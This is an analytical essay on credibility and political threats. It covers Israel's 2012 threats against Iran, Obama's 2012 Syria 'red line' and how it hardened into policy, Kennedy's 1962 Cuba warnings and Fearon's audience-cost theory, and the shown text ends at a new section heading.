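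Nobody else in the government can add much to Pardo's account, because Netanyahu and Barak kept their intentions to themselves. They had cabinet ministers sign an extra secrecy agreement, and they knew that some of their security chiefs talked to American counterparts every day. Yaakov Amidror, Netanyahu's national security adviser, told Sobelman he believed they were serious, but he didn't claim to know. Pardo thought that if it was a deception, at most two people knew. Barak says there was no secret chamber in which the Americans could have discovered that it was all a bluff, but he would presumably say so whether or not it was one.

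Alternatively, Netanyahu may have wanted to attack and others may have stopped him. In 2010 he and Barak ordered the armed forces to a level of readiness called P Plus, reportedly a code for preparing a strike, but the military and security chiefs resisted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel leaders ordered preparedness for Iran strike in 2010* (2012), even this order may have been only a signal. In November 2010, by Barak's account, Ashkenazi told a meeting of ministers and commanders that the preparations had not yet "crossed the threshold of operational capability", which ended the matter for the time being.

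In recordings broadcast by Israeli television in 2015, Barak gave a different reason each time for Israel not attacking Iran. According to Ynet, he blamed Ashkenazi in 2010, two ministers who changed their minds at the next attempt, and the timing of a joint exercise with the Americans in 2012. Barak confirmed that the recordings were authentic, according to a CNN report carried by Gant News. He had tried to prevent the broadcast, which suggests that his remarks were not meant to influence the public, although politicians can flatter their own records in private too.

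The New York Times concludes that Israel came far closer to attacking Iran in 2012 than anyone had previously reported. That summer, American satellites picked up clusters of Israeli aircraft in what looked like early preparations. Israel's military and intelligence services had shortened the time they would need for the last steps. Michael Oren, Israel's ambassador in Washington, went to bed with his phone by his ear in case he had to tell the White House that an attack had begun. One former senior security official said he had not believed Netanyahu was serious until then. Israel's leaders dropped the plan in October.

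Netanyahu told the newspaper that the threat "was not a bluff" and that he would have attacked if he'd had a cabinet majority. Barak says he stopped supporting a strike because too little time remained between the joint exercise and the American election. Ross thinks the armed forces didn't want to do it, and The Conversation reports that their commanders were unanimous. These accounts could all be true. Barak's is a little odd, though, because he chose the exercise dates that he later gave as the obstacle. He had agreed with Panetta to move the exercise to October, which by his own account left Israel free to attack until well into September.

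Both men had reasons to insist that the threat was real. Netanyahu gave his interview in August 2019, a few weeks before an election in which he faced Benny Gantz, who had been chief of staff in 2012 and had opposed the attack. It suited him to say that others had held him back. He also acknowledged that President Trump might seek a settlement with Iran, though he said publicly that this didn't worry him. Admitting that his last threat was empty would have made any future threat to attack less believable.

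Barak held grudges against Ashkenazi. The Jewish Chronicle's *Why did Barak leak details of Iran attack plans* reports that the two ministers he blamed for backing out were close to Netanyahu, so many Israelis took the recordings as a criticism of the prime minister too. In the memoir, Barak also defends a political decision. He had left the Labor Party in January 2011 to stay in Netanyahu's government, which angered many colleagues, and he writes that his real reason, which he could not tell them, was the approaching decision on Iran. That defence works only if there was a real decision to make. The memoir is also selective. A critical review, +972 Magazine's *The attack on Iran that wasn't*, observes that Barak never mentions Fordow, the underground enrichment plant at the centre of the preparations. Daoud's *Israeli Defense Officials Say Country's Military Capabilities Have Improved* reports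 that Israeli defence officials rejected his portrait of a reluctant military.

Netanyahu and Barak most likely built a real ability to attack and used it to press Washington before making a final decision on whether to strike. Barak told Sobelman that people believed in the threat because "it was all real, which doesn't necessarily mean that we would have done it". Ilan Goldenberg, a former Pentagon official, likewise recalls that Israel hadn't decided.

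Barak's memoir also supports this. He writes that he and Netanyahu had agreed to attack only if every other way of stopping Iran had failed, the zone of immunity was close, and Israel had secured international legitimacy, "most of all from the Americans". If that is accurate, their intention to attack depended partly on what Washington did. Sanctions that stopped Iran would have made an attack unnecessary, and firm American opposition would have left one of their conditions unmet. Nobody could have said in the summer of 2012 whether the threat was earnest, because nobody had yet decided whether to attack.

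It was also possible to support threatening Iran without wanting a war. Ashkenazi, by then retired, said in 2012 that the danger was not yet close enough for an attack, but that Israel should maintain "a credible, realistic military threat" alongside sanctions and covert action, according to The Forward's *Ex-Military Chief*. Keeping such a threat credible requires trained crews and a workable plan, which a prime minister can then use to attack. JTA reported that current and former commanders feared a calculated bluff was becoming a commitment to strike. Ignatius thought Netanyahu was close to having to attack to save face. Moving the date to 2013 let him avoid attacking without losing face.

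Netanyahu's complaint about the "red light" is weak evidence of what he would have done if Israel had been free to strike. RealClearWorld wrote that Israel publicly presented itself as eager to strike but restrained. A leader who does not want to attack can safely say this for as long as the restraint lasts.

### What Washington gave and what it refused

American officials disagreed about whether the threat was real. Most analysts and officials at first thought Netanyahu was bluffing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu steered US toward war with Iran*. By February 2012 Panetta saw a "strong likelihood" of an attack before June. Gary Samore, who coordinated Obama's policy on weapons of mass destruction, recalls that Vice President Biden still "thought it was all a big bluff" while Obama and Panetta felt the pressure. The administration acted on the possibility of an attack anyway,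 as the patron does in the worked example. Samore says stopping the Israelis became, in some ways, a more immediate objective than stopping Iran.

Israel got most of the sanctions it wanted. The US Treasury had held back measures against Iran's central bank and oil sector, partly because it feared they would raise oil prices. After heavy Israeli lobbying, Congress passed them in December 2011, unanimously in the Senate, and the European Union followed with an oil embargo. Iran's crude exports fell by 60 percent. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, told Sobelman that Obama would eventually have imposed such sanctions anyway, but that it might have taken another year or so without the Israeli campaign.

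Obama's March statements were another concession, and the Pentagon offered more tangible reassurance. It had built a full-size replica of Fordow in an American desert and destroyed it with a 30,000-pound bomb, and Panetta brought Barak to his office to watch the film. The film addressed the Israeli worry about whether the United States could destroy such a site later, but it could not resolve Barak's other worry about whether a president would choose to do so.

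The administration also found the Israeli threat useful. American diplomats cited it when asking China, Russia, India and the Europeans to buy less Iranian oil, presenting sanctions as the alternative to an Israeli war. The worked example leaves out this benefit, which may make a patron less eager to silence a client's threats.

Obama refused to set a deadline or make a binding promise to use force, and he did not approve an Israeli strike. The New York Times reports that the White House decided neither to join such a strike nor to stand in its way. It quietly moved ships, aircraft and missile defences to the Gulf in case war came, and announced some deployments as routine so that Israel would not take them as encouragement. It also sent a senior official to Israel every few weeks. Dan Shapiro, the ambassador, said each visit probably prevented a strike for a couple of weeks before and after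 it, since an Israeli leader who attacked then would have been deceiving a guest. Burns recalls a concern in Washington that the campaign's main aim was to manoeuvre Obama into an American attack, with tougher sanctions, which did follow, as the second-best result.

Netanyahu also got something he did not want when the United States opened secret talks with Iran, which led to the 2015 nuclear agreement he called a "historic mistake". Ross says that Israeli pressure affected the decision to begin talking "without a doubt". Ned Price, a spokesman for Obama's National Security Council, disagrees and points out that Obama had promised such diplomacy in 2007, before Netanyahu returned to office. Burns thinks the Israeli preparations added urgency to a course that already interested the administration. A client that pushes its patron to reduce the risk of war cannot control whether the patron does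 so by making a deal with the enemy.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Netanyahu did attack Iran in June 2025, and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites too. The New York Times' *How Trump Shifted on Iran Under Pressure From Israel* (2025) reports that President Trump had spent the first months of his term holding back an Israeli assault on Iran's nuclear programme. By the end of May, American spy agencies had concluded that Netanyahu was planning one.

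In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war against Iran together. *How Trump decided to go to war* (Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Netanyahu came to the Oval Office on 11 February, while American officials were negotiating with Iran, determined to keep Trump "on the path to war". *Who really dragged whom into the war with Iran* (Israel Hayom, 2026) describes him arguing that the blow of 2025 had been severe but that Iran required a more devastating one. The extent of his influence on the decision is disputed. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) dismisses the idea that he pushed Trump into the war and finds it more remarkable that Trump chose to fight alongside Israel, which no president had offered to do in such a major campaign.

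These events count against the view that Netanyahu would never order an attack on Iran, and they make his 2019 claim somewhat easier to believe. They don't show that he would have ordered one in 2012, because his circumstances had since changed. In 2012 Israel had limited ability to sustain operations so far away and had to expect heavy retaliation from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group allied with Iran. By June 2025 Israel had badly weakened both Hezbollah and Iran's air defences. The US president had also changed, as had the generals and ministers whom Netanyahu and Barak blamed for stopping them.

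The 2025 attack also shows that the American fear of 2012 was reasonable. Israel began a war that President Trump had been trying to put off, and within days he was considering whether to join it. He may have been dragged in or seen an opportunity he liked, and the order of events fits either explanation. The more practical lesson for an adversary is that the judgement that Netanyahu wouldn't attack, which was right for 2012, was badly wrong by June 2025.

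## Was Obama's 2012 remark on Syria a slip, a campaign line or a warning?

President Obama set a red line for Syria three weeks before Netanyahu complained that Washington would not set one for Iran. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, was fighting a civil war that activists said had already killed some 20,000 people, and outsiders believed he had a large stock of chemical weapons. Obama said that moving or using those weapons would cross a red line. People have since explained his words as a slip, an election-year line for voters, or a deliberate warning to Assad.

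### What Obama said

On 20 August 2012 Obama dropped in unannounced on a White House press briefing, saying his press secretary, Jay Carney, had told him the reporters were missing him. The White House transcript covers 22 minutes. He opened with Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and the money his health care law had saved its members. The first three reporters asked about a Republican Senate candidate's comments on rape, the tone of the presidential campaign, attacks on coalition troops in Afghanistan, and the economy.

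The last reporter was Chuck Todd of NBC News, according to govinfo's *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Following a Press Briefing* (2012). He asked whether Obama envisioned using American forces in Syria, if only to keep the chemical weapons safe, and whether Obama was confident that the weapons were secure. In the same turn he also asked, on an unrelated subject, whether Mitt Romney, Obama's Republican opponent, was hiding something in his tax returns.

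Obama answered the question about tax returns first. On Syria, he discussed Assad's lost legitimacy, $82 million in humanitarian aid and help for the opposition in thinking about a political transition before turning to chemical weapons. He said he had "at this point, not ordered military engagement", but that the weapons concerned America's close allies, "including Israel", as well as America itself. He said his government had told Assad and "other players on the ground" that it would be a red line to see "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He added, "That would change my calculus."

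The remark was a poor rule for Assad to follow. Obama didn't specify how many weapons made "a whole bunch", and "moving around" could include an army moving its stockpile somewhere safer. The consequence was even vaguer, since saying that his calculus would change committed Obama only to reconsidering. Listeners heard a threat of force because Todd had asked about using the military, and Obama's earlier phrase "at this point" implied that he might use it later.

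In reply to a follow-up question, Obama said he wasn't absolutely confident that the weapons were safe. He added that the United States had told every player in the region "in no uncertain terms" that this was a red line, and that there would be "enormous consequences" if it saw movement or use. By leaving out "a whole bunch" this time, he lowered the threshold he had set about a minute earlier, and he also raised the consequence.

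The next day Klapper (2012), in *Obama calls WMD his 'red line' in Syria*, reported for the Associated Press that Obama had outlined for the first time the point at which he might feel forced to intervene militarily. But Obama had presented the line as one he had already communicated, which was true to some extent.

### The weeks before

American officials had been warning Syria since July. On 12 July the Pentagon press secretary, George Little, said that using chemical weapons "would cross a serious red line", according to *Little* (2012), a story distributed by DVIDS, the US military's media service. Later that month a Syrian foreign ministry spokesman drew wide attention with remarks about the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Syria had threatened to use them if foreigners attacked. On 23 July Obama told a convention of veterans that Assad and those around him would be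 "held accountable" by the international community and the United States if they made the "tragic mistake" of using them, according to UPI (2012).

Ben Rhodes, then a deputy national security adviser for communications and speechwriting, describes that July warning in the Miller Center's *Ben Rhodes Oral History, interview 2*. Intelligence reports had begun to mention possible use of chemical weapons, so officials added a scripted passage to the speech. The passage did not contain the words "red line", and Rhodes calls its wording "kind of an ambiguous formulation".

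Peter Baker and three colleagues published the fullest reconstruction of what happened next in The New York Times in May 2013. New intelligence suggested that Assad might be preparing to use the weapons. Denis McDonough, the deputy national security adviser, held a hurried series of meetings on the weekend of 18 and 19 August. Officials judged the military options impractical. They sent Assad secret messages through Russia and Iran, and decided that Obama would also speak about the issue publicly. Advisers who attended the meetings recalled no discussion of the phrase "red line", and some were surprised to hear him use it.

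Other sources support parts of this account. Jeffrey Goldberg's later interview with Obama, which Business Today reprinted as *The Obama Doctrine*, also places the remark at a time when the administration suspected that Assad was considering a chemical attack. Yacoubian, in *Critical Junctures US Policy Syria*, a study based partly on interviews with former officials, finds that the weapons had worried the administration since the start of the conflict. Thousands of portable anti-aircraft missiles had been left unsecured after Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in Libya, and officials feared that extremists might get hold of Syria's chemical munitions in the same way. This may be why Obama mentioned chemical weapons being moved around as well as being used.

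Obama's claim to have "a range of contingency plans" was also reasonable. The Arms Control Association noted that the US military had reportedly finished its initial planning for operations in Syria, including securing the chemical weapons if the government collapsed. Officials can have a plan for that emergency and still see no practical way to stop a government in firm control of its weapons from using them.

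### Was the phrase a slip?

The advisers' surprise is the best evidence that Obama improvised the phrase. ABC News' *Obama's Off-the-Cuff 'Red Line' Creates Syria Dilemma* also reports that the warning went much further than aides had planned and that some reportedly wished he could take the words back. The transcript suggests improvisation too, since speechwriters are unlikely to have chosen "a whole bunch" as a threshold for war or placed the warning after a discussion of Swiss bank accounts.

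Obama's team could also control its language on Syria when it wanted to. Rhodes says that Obama was ambivalent in August 2011 about calling on Assad to go. He eventually agreed to do so together with other governments, but in a written statement, because he did not want to make too much of the announcement. He made the 2012 remark in a spoken answer to a question.

Carney rejected this account. On 6 May 2013 he told reporters that Obama's use of the term "was deliberate and based on U.S. policy", according to The Washington Times (2013). By then American intelligence agencies thought that Assad had used chemical weapons on a small scale, and Obama was under pressure to respond. Aides who regretted the red line had reason to say they had not suggested it, and a press secretary could hardly say that the president had threatened war by accident. Carney spoke on the record while the aides spoke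 anonymously, so he is easier to hold to account but was less free to admit a mistake.

Carney also argued that Obama had never said "if x happens, then y would happen". That is a fair reading of the first answer, in which Obama promised only to recalculate, but a strained reading of the second, in which he said there would be enormous consequences if he saw movement or use.

Stanley Kurtz, a conservative commentator, made a stronger case in National Review that the remark wasn't a slip. The Times account had suggested that Obama might have picked up the phrase "red line" from election-year conversations about Iran. Kurtz pointed out that the Pentagon had applied it to Syria more than a month earlier and that it was common in public discussion of Syria's weapons, so Obama need not have confused the two countries. But speakers naturally use familiar phrases when they improvise. Kurtz's evidence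 shows that the phrase was familiar, but not that anyone at the weekend meetings chose it.

Obama's answer to the follow-up question is harder to explain as a slip. People who misspeak sometimes repeat themselves, but Obama used the phrase more forcefully the second time and said it described a message his government had already delivered. Even if he first said "red line" by accident, he seems to have been content with it a minute later.

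The official record notes that the White House corrected one slip from that afternoon, when Obama said a bill would assure people that their taxes would not "go down" instead of "go up". Nobody corrected the Syria answer. This is weak evidence that officials approved of it, because changing a president's foreign policy is beyond what a transcript editor can do.

### Was it a campaign line?

The columnist Michael Barone suggests in the Washington Examiner's *Where the red line came from* that Obama may have wanted to pre-empt a Republican attack. Romney had called for arming Syrian opposition groups three months before the remark, and the Republican convention was due to open a week after it. Four days after Obama spoke, Romney said he would send troops to Syria to stop chemical weapons from spreading. In the candidates' foreign policy debate on 22 October, Syria came up 28 times and Obama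 held his own.

The timing is weak evidence that the remark was a campaign line, because almost anything a president says in August of an election year comes shortly before a convention. Romney's statement about troops came too late to have prompted the remark. Obama's strong debate performance suggests that the red line may have helped him, but he could have benefited from it without having drawn it for that purpose. Barone offers the campaign motive only as a possibility.

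The way Obama used the briefing also counts against this reading. He opened with a message for voters about Medicare. If he had wanted them to hear a tough line on Syria, he could have put it in his opening remarks, where he would have controlled the wording, but he spoke about Syria only when Todd asked.

Obama's staff did little with the line the next day, when they flew with him to a campaign rally in Ohio. The American Presidency Project's *Press Gaggle by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2012) shows a campaign spokeswoman opening with education policy and student loans. Syria again came up because of a reporter, who asked why Obama did not use the same "red line language" about Iran, a question Netanyahu would soon ask. Earnest replied that each situation was different. He said that using Syria's chemical weapons, or letting them spread, would be "a grave mistake", but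 did not say "red line" himself.

The campaign may still have influenced how Obama answered, since a candidate on camera has reason to sound firm. Rhodes describes similar pressure in 2011, when reporters kept asking why the administration would not call for Assad to go and it became hard to stay silent. Such pressure could explain a few extra words in August 2012, but not the weekend meetings or the messages sent through Moscow and Tehran.

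The Syrian government publicly described the remark as electioneering. Qadri Jamil, a deputy prime minister, called Obama's threats "simply propaganda linked to the US elections" after meeting Russia's foreign minister in Moscow, according to AFP's *Top Syria minister dismisses Obama threat* (2012). But Fox News' *Syria minister warns US against intervention* reports that he also said the threats showed the West was looking for a pretext to intervene. If he believed that, he can't have thought the threats were only for American voters. Jamil was speaking in public beside an important ally, so his words are a poor guide to what the Syrian government believed.

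### A planned warning in unplanned words

The White House could have decided to warn Assad without deciding what Obama would say. Officials planning a public warning would probably have sent private ones at the same time and had a spokesman ready to stand by it the next day, and they did both. If they had also planned the words, the advisers at the meetings should have recognised them and Earnest would probably have repeated them, but neither did. Earnest may simply have been cautious, since he told another reporter that he didn't want to go beyond what the president had said.

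Obama most likely went into the briefing room meaning to warn Assad if the subject came up, and improvised the phrase, the threshold and the "enormous consequences". His later comments fit this. In September 2013 he said that when he spoke of his calculus at a press conference, "I didn't pluck it out of thin air" (Greenberg, 2013, *In Context*). He was defending the decision to treat chemical weapons as a special case, which is compatible with having improvised the sentence.

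Assad was probably the main intended audience, since he had the weapons and had received the private messages. Israel was another. The Times account, as Barone summarises it, suggests that Obama spoke partly out of concern that Israel might take action. He mentioned Israel by name and was already trying to keep it from attacking Iran. But the evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence that he wanted to deter Assad.

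None of this shows whether Obama would have used force. He could have sincerely wanted Assad to keep the weapons locked up without having decided what to do if Assad didn't. The officials had just judged the military options impractical, so they had presumably not agreed on one. "Change my calculus" may therefore have accurately described his intentions, and "enormous consequences" may have exaggerated them.

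One aide later told the Times that Obama had been thinking of an attack causing mass fatalities, not small-scale episodes, and complained that this nuance "got completely dropped". "A whole bunch" suggests something large, but Obama himself left the phrase out when he repeated the warning, so reporters weren't solely to blame.

### Three other improvised threats

President Truman frightened an ally with an answer at a press conference on 30 November 1950. Chinese troops had just driven back the American-led advance in Korea, and Truman said the United States would take whatever steps the military situation required. A reporter asked whether that included the atomic bomb. Truman replied that it included every weapon the country had, then said his government had always actively considered using the bomb. He also gave the impression that the commander in the field would decide whether to use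 it.

The White House clarified the same day that only the president could authorise the use of the bomb, and that Truman had not done so. This corrected the most alarming mistake, about who would give the order, but left open the possibility that Truman would give it. The news had already reached London, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days to find out what Truman intended. Although Truman's words concerned China, Britain was the first government to change its plans because of them. Attlee's visit led Truman to say publicly that he hoped he would never have to use the bomb.

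Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made a more consequential threat in a speech in Moscow on 10 November 1958. He said the Soviet Union would hand over to East Germany the powers it had held in Berlin since the war. The United States, Britain and France had troops in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, and the change would have given a government they did not recognise control over their access to the city. The historian Vladislav Zubok calls this ultimatum mostly improvised.

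Khrushchev's government backed up his speech on 27 November with a formal note giving the Western powers six months to agree to turn West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city". After that, it would make its own arrangement with East Germany. Diplomats had to answer the note, whatever they thought of the speech. Khrushchev let the deadline pass in May 1959, while the foreign ministers were negotiating. His government had turned an improvised threat into official policy without settling whether he would carry it out.

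A smaller American case shows that a correction can also create policy. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear weapons policy, describes it in Arms Control Wonk's *Deterring Syria's CW* (2012). In 1996 a reporter asked William Perry, the defence secretary, whether the United States would use force to stop Libya from finishing a suspected chemical weapons factory. Perry gave the stock answer that he wouldn't rule anything in or out. Reporters took him to mean nuclear weapons, but Lewis is fairly sure he didn't.

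Perry eventually clarified his careless answer in a statement that Lewis paraphrases as "not that we would, but we might". In 1997, the Defense Department reprinted the statement in an official publication on weapons proliferation, where other officials could consult it. Lewis says the Clinton administration never worked out how to answer the question cleanly.

Lewis told this story because Obama had avoided the same trouble. Obama never specified conventional weapons, yet nobody thought he was threatening Syria with nuclear ones. Lewis concluded that people "listen to the music, not the words". Obama's listeners also seem to have ignored his qualifications and remembered that he had threatened force.

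### How the phrase became policy

For months, officials in Obama's government repeated the warning in varying words. They did not immediately correct the remark, as Truman's government had done with his, or restate it in a formal document, as Khrushchev's had.

| Date | Speaker | What would cross the line | Stated consequence | Said "red line"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2012 | Pentagon press secretary | Use | Syrian officials held accountable | Yes |
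| 23 July 2012 | Obama, from a script | Use | Assad and those around him held accountable | No |
| 20 August 2012 | Obama, answering questions | "A whole bunch" moving or in use, then any movement or use | A changed "calculus", then "enormous consequences" | Yes |
| 21 August 2012 | Deputy press secretary | Use or proliferation | Officials held accountable | No |
| Early December 2012 | Obama, apparently from a script | Use | "Consequences", and Assad held accountable | No |
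| April 2013 | White House, describing a letter to Congress | Use, or transfer to terrorist groups | None specified | Yes |

Obama left the phrase "red line" out of both his scripted warnings. Kurtz treats the December statement as a repetition of the red line, and in substance it was, but Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, was the one who used the words that day. She used them again on 5 December. Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, also used them three days after Obama's statement but refused to say what the consequences would be, according to *Panetta Discusses Syria Situation, Sequestration*.

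Kurtz argues that if the August remark had been a mistake, the administration could have backed away from it in December instead of repeating it. How much the repetition tells us depends on how hard it was to back away. Suppose an observer starts by thinking that the phrase was equally likely to have been planned or a slip, and that governments later repeat 60 percent of the threats they planned. If they repeat only 10 percent of slips, the repetition should raise the observer's estimate that the phrase was planned from 50 to about 86 percent. If withdrawing a president's words is so embarrassing that governments repeat half of all slips, the estimate should rise only to about 55 percent. (These percentages are invented.)

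The second assumption seems closer to the truth. By December, newspapers around the world had reported the red line, and withdrawing it while Assad might be preparing his weapons could have looked like permission to use them. Leaders may also expect voters to punish a retreat. The December statements are therefore weak evidence of what Obama planned in August, though they strongly suggest that his government had accepted the line by the end of the year.

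Reporters also helped make the remark policy, because officials had to answer their questions about it. On 29 April 2013 one of them asked Carney, "where exactly is that red line?", which assumed that there was one. Carney replied that using chemical weapons or transferring them to terrorist groups would cross it, according to the American Presidency Project. The White House had given the same definition when it described its letter to Congress that month, and had declared that Obama "has set a clear red line", according to another transcript from the American Presidency Project.

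This line differed slightly from the one Obama had drawn. It was stricter about use, since it dropped the phrase "a whole bunch" and even a small attack would cross it, but more lenient about movement, since Assad could now shift his weapons between his own bases as long as he did not give them to terrorists. The new wording was easier to apply, but it came after American intelligence agencies had concluded, with varying confidence, that Syria had used sarin, a nerve agent, on a small scale. The White House had therefore clarified the threat just as it had to decide whether to act on it.

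On 21 August 2013 Assad's forces killed more than a thousand people with sarin in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Obama prepared missile strikes, then decided to ask Congress to authorise them. It became clear that he would not get the votes, and he dropped the strikes in favour of an agreement with Russia to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

During the crisis Obama tried to present the red line as the world's rather than his own. He had said in April that chemical weapons would be a "game-changer" for the international community as well as for the United States. In Stockholm on 4 September he said, "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line", and pointed to the treaty banning the weapons and to Congress's ratification of it. Greenberg, who compared the statements for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that Obama was explaining why the line existed, not denying that he had used the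 phrase. But the treaty does not commit the United States to bomb a government that uses chemical weapons, and Obama had made that part of the threat himself in the briefing room.

Obama said in January 2017 that he did not regret drawing the line, according to AFP's *Obama doesn't regret 'red line' over Syria conflict* (2017). Rhodes is more inclined to question the 2011 call for Assad to go, because the administration had no strategy for removing him. He says the later "red line" phrase "became fixed in stone", but he hesitates to blame Obama for it because presidents say so many things.

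## Can a threat made for voters bind the leader who made it?

Obama's government spent a year defending a phrase he had probably improvised. President John F. Kennedy drew his red line against Soviet missiles in Cuba more carefully, in September 1962, but six weeks later he said he should not have drawn one at all. Because he taped many of his meetings, his case is unusually useful for studying whether a threat made largely for people at home can limit what a leader does next.

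### Kennedy draws a line

The Soviet Union was sending arms to Fidel Castro's Cuba that summer, and Congress was up for election in November. According to *The Presidential Recordings John F. Kennedy* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001), the Republican senators Kenneth Keating and Bourke Hickenlooper alleged that Kennedy was hiding the truth about Soviet activities on the island. Kennedy did know, but hadn't announced, that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed eight sites for anti-aircraft missiles there on 29 August. These missiles could shoot down planes but were no danger to American cities.

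Kennedy met his advisers on 4 September to draft a statement. He expected the discovery to leak within days, and said everyone would then want to know what the government was going to do about it. His brother Robert, the attorney general, also wanted to warn Moscow. Robert thought the Soviet Union would eventually put surface-to-surface missiles in Cuba, but would find this harder once the president had publicly ruled them out. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wanted to reassure Latin American governments. The warning therefore had several audiences, but Kennedy issued it that day because of his critics at home.

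Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, worried that Congress and the public could use the president's words as "a lever" unless the government already knew exactly what it would do if the missiles came. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said a preliminary analysis left him feeling that "we wouldn't have to act", but Rusk replied that they would. In his written analysis, however, Bundy judged such missiles probably unacceptable, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

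Fear of critics also shaped the wording. One draft threatened action if the Soviet Union gave Cuba "a significant offensive capability". McNamara objected that Cuba already had 16 MiG fighters, and Robert Kennedy imagined a congressman asking why the president wasn't already acting. Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, said he didn't know what an offensive weapon was. The president suggested naming ground-to-ground missiles, which made the line more exact. Rusk proposed a vaguer consequence, that "the greatest questions would arise" if such weapons appeared.

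The published version, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Statement on Cuba*, reported no evidence of "offensive ground-to-ground missiles" and warned that otherwise "the gravest issues would arise". Nine days later, in *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1962) went further. He dismissed talk of invading Cuba but promised to do "whatever must be done" if the island became "an offensive military base of significant capacity for the Soviet Union". When a reporter asked how he would recognise such a base, he said that if Cuba could carry out offensive actions against the United States, "the United States would act".

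Most of Kennedy's advisers thought he was forbidding something that wouldn't happen. On 19 September American intelligence agencies judged that putting nuclear missiles in Cuba would not fit the Soviet Union's usual caution. Bundy wrote in *Danger and Survival*, his 1988 history of nuclear decisions, that the administration had issued its warnings because domestic politics required them and hadn't seriously expected the missiles. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, told a conference in 1987 that the president had drawn the line where he thought the Soviet Union was not and would not be. Sorensen suggested that if Kennedy had known 40 missiles were on their way, he might have drawn the line at 100.

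Sorensen was speculating 25 years later, and his account doesn't fit everyone in the administration. Robert Kennedy expected missiles eventually, and John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected that the Soviet Union was building air defences in Cuba to protect something. But when the missiles turned up, the president said that few of his advisers had foreseen them, which fits Bundy's and Sorensen's recollections.

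### Kennedy meets his own words

A U-2 found the missiles on 14 October. Two days later Bundy asked his colleagues how much they changed the strategic balance, leaving aside what the government had said, which he knew it was "very hard locked on to". The exchange appears in the transcript by Naftali and Zelikow, in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. McNamara answered that the military chiefs thought the balance had changed substantially, but that his own view was "Not at all". Kennedy, too, doubted that it mattered where a missile came from, since the Soviet Union could already destroy the United States. Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* counts all three men as agreeing that the missiles did not realistically increase the military threat. (Lower-level government specialists had unanimously judged that such missiles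 would improve the Soviet position.)

"Last month I should have said that we don't care," Kennedy told the meeting. Because he had said he would not allow the missiles, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks to the United States.

This is strong evidence that the September statements constrained him, but weaker evidence that he feared the voters. The risks he mentioned seem to be foreign, since he had just been talking about the Soviet Union building up its bases in Cuba and then squeezing the West in Berlin. A leader can feel bound by a public threat because retreating would make his enemy take the next one less seriously, even if nobody at home would mind.

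McNamara was more explicit about domestic politics. After the president left the room, he told the others that the missiles were "primarily a domestic political problem". He then went back over Kennedy's words and pointed out that the president had promised to act, but not to invade. Acting could mean watching Cuba constantly, searching ships for further weapons and warning Khrushchev that a launch from Cuba would bring a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. McNamara said he had designed this package to meet the requirement for action in the paragraph he had read out. Marshall Carter, McCone's deputy, doubted that it would be enough, because to the American people action meant military action.

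Kennedy's advisers thus had to propose plans that fit what he had told a reporter. His answer made doing nothing very hard, but it didn't settle whether he should bomb, invade or search ships. The word "act" was vague enough to allow the naval blockade he announced on 22 October. Bundy also used the September warnings to argue that a small air strike on the missiles alone would be easier to defend, because the United States would be doing only what it had repeatedly said it would have to do.

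Kennedy might have acted even if he had made no threat in September. His advisers worried that Latin American governments would see the United States do nothing about the missiles, and the Soviet Union had deceived him by publicly denying any need for missiles abroad. In his memoir *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy recalled telling his brother that he would have been impeached if he hadn't acted, and the president agreeing. That sounds like an audience cost, but the brothers may have meant that Americans would not have forgiven any president who tolerated the missiles, even one who had made no threat.

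Kennedy's warnings failed to keep the missiles out. The missiles were already at sea on 4 September, and on 16 October Kennedy wondered whether he should have spoken before the summer. CIA (1964) later reconstructed the Soviet decision and concluded that Khrushchev had believed, at least until September, that the United States would very probably acquiesce. A public threat can bind the leader who makes it even if it reaches the adversary too late.

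Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. He kept the Turkish promise secret, so he did not have to defend it to voters. This suggests another limit on voters' power to bind him, since they could punish him only for what they knew about.

### Why punishment at home could inform an enemy abroad

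Kennedy found his words a burden, but James Fearon argued in a 1994 article on domestic audiences that such burdens are useful. If voters punish leaders who back down, a leader who doesn't want to fight has reason to leave a confrontation early. As it continues, the leaders who remain are increasingly those who will fight, so adversaries can learn about a leader's resolve from whether he stays in.

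The invented leader would again lose 10 by fighting and 6 by letting the adversary cross her line, but her audience cost now starts at zero and rises by 1 with each week of public confrontation. In the third week she would still rather retreat, since that would lose her 9, but by the fifth week retreating would lose her 11 and she would rather fight. An adversary that finds her still refusing to retreat in the fifth week should expect a war unless it gives way.

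Now suppose her opponent would suffer the same losses, but his public hardly follows foreign affairs, so each week adds only a quarter of a point to the penalty he would face for retreating. Retreat remains his better choice until the seventeenth week. If both leaders know this, he has good reason to retreat first, because if he waits, retreat will stop being the better choice for her.

In Fearon's more complicated model, neither side knows how much the other would lose by fighting, but the result is similar. The side whose audience costs rise faster is always less likely to back down. Military strength that both sides can see has no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because both had taken it into account before starting. Fearon expected audience costs to rise faster in democracies than in dictatorships, and so expected democracies to signal their intentions more clearly.

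For this to work, people at home must punish a retreat, the leader must expect them to, and the adversary must know enough about the leader's politics to draw the right conclusion. The punishment also has to outweigh whatever the leader could gain by bluffing. Political scientists have found the first condition easiest to test, because they can ask people how they would respond to a retreat.

### Do people punish empty threats?

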